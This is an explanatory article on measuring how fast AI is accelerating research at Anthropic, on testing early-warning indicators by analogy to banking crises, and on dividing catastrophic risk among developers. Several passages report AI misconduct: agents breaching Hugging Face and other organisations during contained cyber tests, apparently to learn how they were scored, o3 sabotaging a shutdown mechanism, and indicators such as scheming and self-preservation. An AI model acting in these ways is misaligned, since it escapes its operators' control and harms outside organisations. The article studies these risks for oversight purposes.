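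An index of this type doesn't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude took over 26% of the work that staff used to do and finished it instantly, staff would still have the other 74% to do, so the company could work at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The index also leaves out AI's help with work that people lead.

OpenAI instead publishes its agents' success rates on its own research tasks. These rates differ widely between types of work, a pattern known as a jagged frontier, and the parts of the job that AI does worst can slow down the rest. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reports a share of work and OpenAI a success rate, so readers can't compare the figures to tell which company's research is speeding up more.

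### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

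METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team shared this judgement, which was based on all the evidence. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of its earlier progress in one. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

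### How to estimate a change in speed

An estimate like this compares two slopes. A simple method fits a line with one bend:

score = a + b₁t before the break

score = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ) after the break

Here t is the date of a model, τ is the date of the break, a is the score at t = 0, and b₁ and b₂ are the points gained per year before and after the break. The acceleration is R = b₂/b₁. If scores rose by 8 points a year before the break and 15 points a year after it, R would be about 1.9.

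An error in the earlier slope can matter as much as one in the later slope. If the earlier slope were really 10 points a year, R would fall to 1.5, and if it were 6, R would rise to 2.5, so a two-point error can raise R by more than it can lower it. METR's interval is lopsided in the same direction, extending 0.4 below the estimate and 0.9 above it.

The break date matters too. The table shows three invented series, each with a score every six months for three years. Each slope uses only the first and last scores on its side of the break, to keep the arithmetic short.

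| Series | Scores | R, break at 1.5 years | R, break at 2 years | R, break at 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration | 100, 105, 110, 115, 120, 130, 140 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| One-off jump | 100, 105, 110, 115, 120, 135, 140 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Steady growth, one low score | 100, 105, 110, 115, 117, 125, 130 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 |

In the first series, the rate of progress doubles at two years, and placing the break six months too early or too late understates the change. In the third series, progress never speeds up, but one score that is low by chance at the break lowers the first slope and raises the second, producing an apparent acceleration of 53%. A regression that uses every score would reduce this error but not remove it. An analyst who tried many break dates and reported the one with the largest acceleration would tend to overstate how much progress sped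 up.

When the break is at two years, a one-off jump and a lasting acceleration give the same answer, so only later models can distinguish them. A year later, the score would be 160 if the acceleration lasted and 150 if the jump was a single event. This is why the unreleased models were so useful to METR. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that these models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. METR dated an unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

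Brinsa notes that METR's interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. That wider range better reflects what can be concluded from the benchmark scores alone.

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

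### Compute, people and AI

One possible cause of the steeper slope after October 2025 is that training compute began growing faster. Its usual growth can't explain the change, because compute was already growing before then and that growth is part of the earlier slope. METR, which saw Anthropic's compute records, was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause.

That doesn't show that AI was the cause, because people could have found better methods without it. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80%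 of the acceleration by October 2026, a figure it calls very uncertain.

The 80% applies only to the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Assuming the causes simply add up, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18), which is less than doubling it, even though the overall pace nearly doubled.

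### The twelvefold claim

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, which took little thought, and one person's productivity gain doesn't necessarily carry over to the company. A researcher who can write ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for chips to run them.

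METR had similar doubts about a survey with the opposite result. Anthropic used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In the write-up of its own survey on AI use, METR (2026) still calls surveys flawed but useful, because they are cheap and can address questions that researchers could hardly study otherwise.

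Cotra argues that the twelvefold figure may not be far off. Her reasoning, with illustrative growth rates, runs as follows:

1. Effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example: fourfold from more compute and sixfold from better methods.
2. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' growth in one, which is 24 × 24, or 576-fold.
3. Compute still supplies only a factor of 4, so better methods must supply 144. That is 6 to the power of 2.77, which means that methods have to improve 2.77 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
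4. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important in a Cobb–Douglas formula and experiment compute doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of 2.77, or about 7.7 times. Cotra's range is 4 to 9.
5. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, Cotra thinks that the increase in labour may have to be about tenfold.

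A tenfold speedup here means that every researcher does ten days of work in one. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams lose time to coordination.

The result depends heavily on step 4. If labour is raised to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the required increase is about 4.3 times, and at 0.3 it is 30 times. The match between Cotra's estimate and the Slack polls therefore doesn't strongly confirm either, although it shows that a twelvefold gain for each person could be consistent with a doubling for the company.

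Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier examined a smaller claim, that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Under its strict test, the claim holds only if the company would be indifferent between keeping its current AI tools and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely, but according to its title, such a gain would mean much shorter timelines. If Cotra's calculation is right, staff are now well past that level.

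### The doubled-progress threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that the company first published in 2023, treats a doubling of progress as a warning sign. As Cotra describes the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it meets two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
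- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to prove that AI was the cause, and it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

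The weakest part of her case is the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, but METR used Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow in its early years. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate before AI contributed much, current progress might be less than twice the policy's baseline. A central estimate of 1.9 leaves little room for such a correction. Still, the threshold is meant as a warning, and the evidence is strong enough for Anthropic to act as though it has been crossed.

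Anthropic's position has moved towards Cotra's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup just below two, and that Anthropic called exceeding two overall "plausible" but thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

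In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, then promised a report within weeks on how fast the company was progressing internally and where it stood against its policy. He accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

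### The sceptics' case

The finding surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Sceptics can question the index because of the kind of task it measures. Naam's case, for example, rests on the gap between benchmarks and companies' records of real work. METR accepts that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and may therefore exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration. But METR also found that the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, so it could instead understate the acceleration. There is still evidence that progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, but it is unclear whether the harder parts of research, such as deciding which question to work on, have sped up as much.

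Another approach is to look for the results of faster research in public records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. This avoids relying on companies' descriptions of themselves. But discoveries come late in the research process, and a developer that finds a better training method may keep it secret, so an acceleration could be well under way before it appeared in public records.

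Sceptics and forecasters also disagree about whether the acceleration will compound. If it does, Cotra's straightforward extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research problems get harder. Suppose one generation of models triples the research a company can do in a month. If the next generation takes twice as much research to build as the last, it will arrive in two thirds of the time. If it takes four times as much, it will take a third longer to arrive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, discusses a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

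METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, chips or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The evidence that AI is speeding up research now is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this acceleration will compound.

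### Redaction and outside checking

The public can't examine most of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

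McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method, but less persuasive for a single figure such as AI's effect on research speed, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to achieve the same effect.

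METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had seen the evidence, were unsure how to combine it, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. A second team with the same access could test whether METR's conclusions depended on its own choices, but outsiders can't test this from the published version.

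Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies routinely report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would reveal less about each company's methods and could still show whether AI was speeding up research across the sector, but they would not show which developer was speeding up most.

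## Testing whether an indicator warns in time

An accurate measure of capability can still be a poor warning of harm. It might rise too late for anyone to act, or rise so often without harm following that people learn to ignore it. Economists have developed tests for both faults by studying banking crises, which have happened often enough to analyze statistically.

### Hits and false alarms

Most indicators vary continuously, so using one as an alarm means choosing a threshold and treating every reading above it as a warning. The alarm's hit rate is the share of crises it preceded, and its false-alarm rate is the share of calm periods in which it was on.

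An alarm with good rates can still be wrong most of the time if crises are rare. Suppose an alarm has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a crisis follows 5% of all periods (the base rate). Over 1,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Alarm on | Alarm off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis follows | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No crisis follows | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

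The alarm is on 230 times and right 40 times, or about 17% of the time. With a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a base rate b, the general formula is

P(crisis, given an alarm) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

At a base rate of 1%, only 4% of the same alarm's warnings would be correct. For half of its warnings to be correct at a base rate of 5%, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 4%.

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth having. The probability of a crisis is 5% overall, but 17% when this alarm is on and 1.3% when it is off. A precaution that would entirely prevent the crisis is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the crisis multiplied by the loss. One that costs 10% of the loss is therefore worth taking only when the alarm is on, while one that costs 1% is worth taking whether or not the alarm is on. The loss from an AI catastrophe would be so large that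 many precautions could be worth taking without waiting for an alarm.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The best-studied warning indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far a country's borrowing has risen above its usual path. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared it with other possible warning signs in 36 countries, using data that went back to 1960 for some of them. They calculated it as follows:

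1. Divide credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP. Government debt stays out, because it tends to grow slowly in booms and quickly after a crisis.
2. Fit a smooth trend to this ratio, using only data up to the quarter in question.
3. Subtract the trend from the ratio. If credit is 130% of GDP and the trend is 118%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for separating slow changes from cycles. If c is the ratio and μ is the trend, the filter chooses the values of μ that minimise

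Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalises gaps between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. A larger λ gives a straighter trend. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data on ordinary business cycles. Drehmann and colleagues assumed that credit cycles last four times as long. Because λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, they multiplied 1,600 by 4⁴ and rounded the result to 400,000.

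They counted an alarm as correct if a crisis began at any time in the next three years. They chose a window over an exact date because they thought that an indicator could detect growing weakness in the banks but not the moment when a crisis would start. They also ignored alarms in the two years after a crisis began, when the warning had already done its job. For the 36 crises with enough data, the results at four of their thresholds were:

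| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate ÷ hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

The threshold of 14 points has the lowest ratio of false alarms to hits but misses more than half of the crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore considered only thresholds that caught at least two thirds of crises, and among these 10 points had the lowest ratio. No other indicator they tested on the full data did as well as the gap by this standard. Bank profits were among the worst, with a ratio above 0.7.

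Crises in their sample came about once every 20 to 25 years per country, so countries spent 12 to 15% of the time in the three years before a crisis. With these base rates, the formula implies that an alarm at 10 points would be right about half the time, and an alarm at 2 points about a quarter of the time. Both estimates are a little high, because Drehmann and colleagues counted a crisis as predicted even if the alarm was on for only part of the three years.

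### The curve that trades hits against false alarms

People disagree about how bad each kind of error is, so they may choose different thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the options by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Engineers first drew these curves to judge radar signals in the Second World War.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises an indicator's performance in one number. A perfect indicator has an AUC of 1, and one no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. Drehmann and colleagues published results for seven thresholds of the credit gap, and joining those points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.84.

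The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Someone worried about catastrophe would want to catch nearly every case and accept many false alarms. A more useful measure for them is the number of false alarms at a hit rate of, say, 95%, which can differ greatly between two indicators with the same AUC.

An indicator with good statistics must also be useful to the people who act on its warnings. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), Drehmann and Juselius turned the practical needs of bank supervisors into statistical tests. The signal must come early enough for a response to work and should not keep switching on and off. Officials must also be able to understand it, since they tend to ignore forecasts they can't interpret.

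Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared six indicators in 26 countries in this way. The credit gap was the best single indicator two to five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments) did better. An indicator's ranking therefore depends on how much notice people need, and an AI indicator that works well a month ahead might be useless a year ahead.

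### How reliable the gap is in real time

The trend is least certain at the most recent date, which matters most for deciding what to do now. Suppose credit reaches 130% of GDP and the trend appears to be 120%, a gap of 10 points. If credit keeps rising for years, a later calculation might put the trend on that same date at 127%, shrinking the gap to 3 points even though the original credit figure was correct.

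Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US credit-to-GDP gap that an official could have estimated in each quarter from 1980 to 2010 with the gap calculated afterwards from the full data. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, mostly because the estimated trend changed and only slightly because statisticians corrected the underlying figures.

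A gap in the top tenth of its historical range counted as an alarm. With λ at 400,000, only 40% of the real-time alarms still counted as alarms with hindsight. The real-time gap was also high in 91% of the quarters that were high with hindsight. It had the wrong sign in 27% of quarters.

False alarms can be expensive. Several methods of estimating the trend would have given one in late 2001, at the end of a recession. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that if regulators had responded by asking banks to hold two percentage points more capital, lending could have fallen by between $45 billion and $141 billion.

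Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied in 2014 that the gap is meant to predict crises, so it should be tested against crises rather than against a later version of itself. They found that a version calculated with hindsight predicted crises better only at horizons under a year. At the longer horizons that matter to supervisors, the real-time gap did much better.

This is a good answer to the claim that revisions make the gap useless as a warning. It is less helpful to an official in one country, whose data will usually include two crises at most, and it doesn't reduce the harm from the false alarm of 2001. Edge and Meisenzahl found another alarm in mid-2003, about four years before the American banking crisis that began in 2007. That alarm counts as false if a crisis must follow within three years, but a supervisor might reasonably call it early.

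A long boom can also weaken the signal by raising the trend. In the Netherlands, the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis did not come until 2008. This problem would be worse for AI. If a capability index were measured against its own trend, the gap would stay near zero as long as capability grew at a constant rate, however dangerous the systems became. Such a gap could detect an acceleration, but a warning about dangerous capability needs a threshold for the level of capability itself.

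An indicator can also fit past crises well but fail to predict new ones. According to *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, economists often chose indicators after a particular crisis, such as Asia's in 1997, to explain it, and the resulting models often failed on new data. Indicators chosen by looking for signs that preceded an AI incident could fail in the same way.

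### Lead time

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the harm. Under Basel III, the international banking rules, an indicator should cross its threshold at least two to three years before a crisis, partly because banks may take a year to raise extra capital.

For an AI indicator that grows exponentially, lead time is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This level is only an illustration, since nobody knows where the danger begins. If the alarm sounds at h hours, the dangerous level is H hours and the horizon doubles every d months, then

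lead time = d × log₂(H/h)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 13 months, or 3.3 doublings, to grow from 16 to 160 hours. An alarm at 16 hours is therefore too late if a response takes 18 months. In 18 months the horizon doubles 4.5 times, growing by a factor of about 23, so the alarm must sound at about 7 hours.

The result is sensitive to the growth rate. The table repeats the calculation with the fastest and slowest of METR's January 2026 trends.

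| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 160 hours | Alarm level for 18 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 10 months | 2 hours |
| 4 months | 13 months | 7 hours |
| 196.5 days | 21 months | 23 hours |

A government that set its alarm at 23 hours, based on the slowest trend, would have only about eight months' notice if the fastest trend were correct. Measurement delays also reduce lead time. If outsiders learn a model's horizon three months after the developer could have known it, the alarm has to allow for 21 months, so it has to be set at about 4 hours instead of 7.

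Uncertainty in a single reading can reduce warning time even more. A time horizon that doubles every four months takes more than 14 months to grow from the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) to the top (66 hours), which is longer than the entire lead time from 16 to 160 hours. A cautious government could base its alarm on the top of the interval. Like lowering the threshold, this would give it more notice but also more false alarms.

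### When there is no catastrophe to test against

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can calculate an indicator's hit rate, and we can infer little about the base rate either. If the risk of catastrophe had been 50% in every year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, there would still have been a 6% chance of four years without one. The record so far rules out enormous risks, but with a yearly risk of 5% or 10%, there would probably have been no catastrophe either.

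Tests therefore have to use smaller incidents in place of catastrophes, which works only where the causes are similar. A chatbot that invents a refund policy probably provides no evidence about large losses of control, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's network without permission may, because it has already escaped some of its operators' control.

Anyone who uses incidents in this way also has to decide in advance which ones count. Otherwise they may be tempted to include only the incidents that an indicator preceded.

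### Five warning levels for loss of control

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they watch for a war that may never come. In a method called "indications and warning", their analysts list the signs they would expect to see beforehand, then record which ones appear. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to loss of control, in which an AI system's operators can no longer prevent or reverse unwanted outcomes. The institute acknowledged at the time that there was not yet any hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control.

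The full report, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), lists seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or operators.
- **Deception:** causing people to believe false things.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised acquisition of resources:** gaining access or permissions beyond what the operators allowed.
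- **Goal misgeneralisation:** pursuing an unintended goal that looked right in training but fails in new situations.
- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

The evidence for these indicators determines one of five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or products |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
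| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in products, or several studies that support the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or signs that become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that undermine safety mechanisms |
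| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators had already appeared in both experiments and products. Because level 1 excludes products, their evidence implies that the level was at least 2 in February 2026.

Some of the signs are so broad that they would be present almost all the time. For example, the report treats security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, and one analysis found such flaws in about 12% of roughly 7,700 files. An alarm based on a sign this common would have high hit and false-alarm rates. Other signs are closer to loss of control. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, although clearer instructions made some models do this less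 often.

The higher levels also come late. Level 4 can include measurable harm, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems involved may already be in wide use by then. AI systems may act too fast for people to intervene after detecting a problem. Levels 1 to 3 are therefore the useful part of the scale for preventing harm. Nobody has measured how often a rise from one of these levels to the next precedes serious harm.

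### What incident counts leave out

Incident databases are a simpler stand-in. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. These figures come from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

The increase could have several causes, because

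reported incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share reported

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 and reported the same share of incidents, a 55% rise in reported incidents would mean that incidents per use fell by 22%. The systems would have become safer to use while causing more harm in total. The count could also rise with no change in harm if journalists became more interested in AI failures.

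Incident counts also depend on who compiles them. A separate monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026. Its recent average was more than 300 a month, about ten times the rate of the AI Incident Database. Each series may be useful for following a trend under its own counting rules, but neither gives the true number of incidents.

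An incident total counts a wrong answer and a network break-in as one incident each, although they differ greatly as evidence of catastrophic risk. It can also miss failures inside AI companies, which outsiders learn about only if the company or a victim discloses them. The average score on an index of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security. If companies became equally reluctant to disclose failures, the incident count could fall while the risk rose.

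### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from two frontier developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have kept them contained. The largest case was an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber test had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

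On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

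Some published indicators had risen about two months before the earliest of Anthropic's breaches and five months before the attack on Hugging Face. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 raised METR's record time horizon to about 12 hours. That month OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability, though its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. By then, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had also collected evidence that models would sometimes evade controls.

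That is weak evidence that the indicators can give a useful warning. Time horizons have risen for years, so they would have risen before any incident in 2026, whatever its cause. The credit gap can be tested more strictly because it falls as well as rises, so economists can check whether it was low in calm periods. An analyst could now choose a threshold that METR's record crossed in February and claim a perfect hit rate from one crossing, but that would repeat the mistake that misled economists after the Asian crisis.

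The 7-hour alarm from the earlier example would also have gone off in February, so a government that needed 18 months to respond would have been far from ready by April. The example assumed that danger began at 160 hours, but these breaches involved models that arrived only months after the record reached 12 hours. A threshold meant for one kind of harm can therefore be much too high for another.

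METR's public chart also lacked two models that mattered, Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's internal model. Incident counts were even slower. At the end of June, public reports contained nothing about the breaches that began in April, because Anthropic did not disclose them until a month later.

Capability also explains only part of what happened. The agents needed enough skill to break in, but they also needed a way out of the test, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. Neither the time horizon nor a cyber rating measures how well a company isolates its tests. Regular checks of that isolation might have given a more specific warning. Their results could fall as well as rise, so analysts could compare breaches after failed checks with breaches after passed ones.

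The institute's warning levels are hard to apply to these cases because the levels largely depend on whether a sign appears in testing or in a product. All of the agents were in tests, which suggests level 1, but they reached real organisations, which suggests at least level 2. A reader who counted the break-ins as measurable harm could argue for level 4.

A fairer test would have to use future incidents. Analysts could publish an indicator, its alarm threshold, a definition of the incident and a time window, then record every alarm, including those not followed by an incident. Economists combined data from many countries to get enough banking crises to study, and AI analysts could combine data from developers in the same way. Five developers observed every quarter would give 20 observations a year. Comparing developers in the same quarter would also show whether those with higher readings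 had more incidents, and a trend shared by all developers could not explain that difference.

A useful alarm could be recorded as false, because it might lead a developer to fix its tests and so prevent a breach. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis make the same point about banks, where a successful response would weaken the link between the credit gap and crises. Incidents at different developers may also share a cause, such as the same outside tester, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

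## Dividing a shared risk among developers

A government that thinks the total risk is too high needs a rule for dividing it among developers, so that it can decide whose work to restrict and who should pay if something goes wrong. Developers' risks can interact, so the risk from a group may be smaller or larger than the sum of its members' risks, and a list of individual risks may not be enough to divide the total.

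An invented case with three developers shows both effects. The yearly probability of a catastrophe depends on which of them are developing frontier AI:

| Who is developing | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| A only | 3% |
| B only | 3% |
| C only | 1% |
| A and B | 4% |
| A and C | 5% |
| B and C | 4% |
| A, B and C | 6% |

These figures could come from the following scenarios, if we ignore the small chance that two of them happen in the same year:

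- **Pathogen (2 points):** a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen. Either A's model or B's would be good enough, but C's is too weak.
- **Loss of control (1 point each):** A, B or C loses control of its own system.
- **Race (1 point):** A and C rush to beat each other to a release and skip safety tests. This happens only if both are developing.

One simple rule is to score each developer as if it were alone, which gives 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. These scores add up to 7 instead of 6 because they count the pathogen scenario twice and leave out the race. Another rule is to score each developer by how far the risk falls when that developer is removed from the full group, which gives 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. These scores add up to 5. They leave out the pathogen scenario, because the terrorist can always use the other model, and count the race twice. B drops from a tie with A for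 the highest score under the first rule to the lowest score under the second.

### Distress at one firm and distress in the system

Financial economists use several formulas to link a single firm to the risk of the whole system. Most start from value at risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a firm has a stated probability of not exceeding. If a bank's weekly 99% VaR is 15%, it loses at most 15% of its market value in 99 weeks out of 100.

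Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when one bank is in a particular state. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, compares two states:

ΔCoVaR = (system's VaR when the bank's loss equals its own 99% VaR) − (system's VaR when the bank's loss is at its median)

They estimate it with a quantile regression, which fits a line to the system's bad outcomes instead of its average ones. If β is the slope of that line,

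ΔCoVaR = β × (bank's 99% VaR − bank's median loss)

If the slope is 0.2, the bank's VaR is 15% and its median loss is zero, the bank's distress is associated with a 3-percentage-point increase in the system's VaR. *CoVaR* bases its estimates on weekly share returns for 1,823 American financial companies between 1971 and 2013. Even in a sample that long, the 99% level corresponds to only the worst 22 weeks.

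Swapping the firm and the system in the same method gives "exposure ΔCoVaR", a measure of the firm's vulnerability. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns vary widely for reasons specific to it. A financial crisis would probably hurt the firm badly, but its bad weeks are weak evidence of a crisis.

The difference is easy to see when returns follow a normal distribution. Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, derive formulas for that case, which at the 99% level come to

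ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × ρ × σₛ

exposure ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × ρ × σᵢ

where ρ is the correlation between the firm's returns and the system's, σₛ is the volatility of the system and σᵢ is the volatility of the firm. Suppose the system's weekly volatility is 2%. A venture capital firm has a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, while a large bank has a volatility of 4% and a correlation of 0.8.

| | ΔCoVaR | Exposure ΔCoVaR |
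|---|---|---|
| Venture capital firm | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Large bank | 3.7 | 7.4 |

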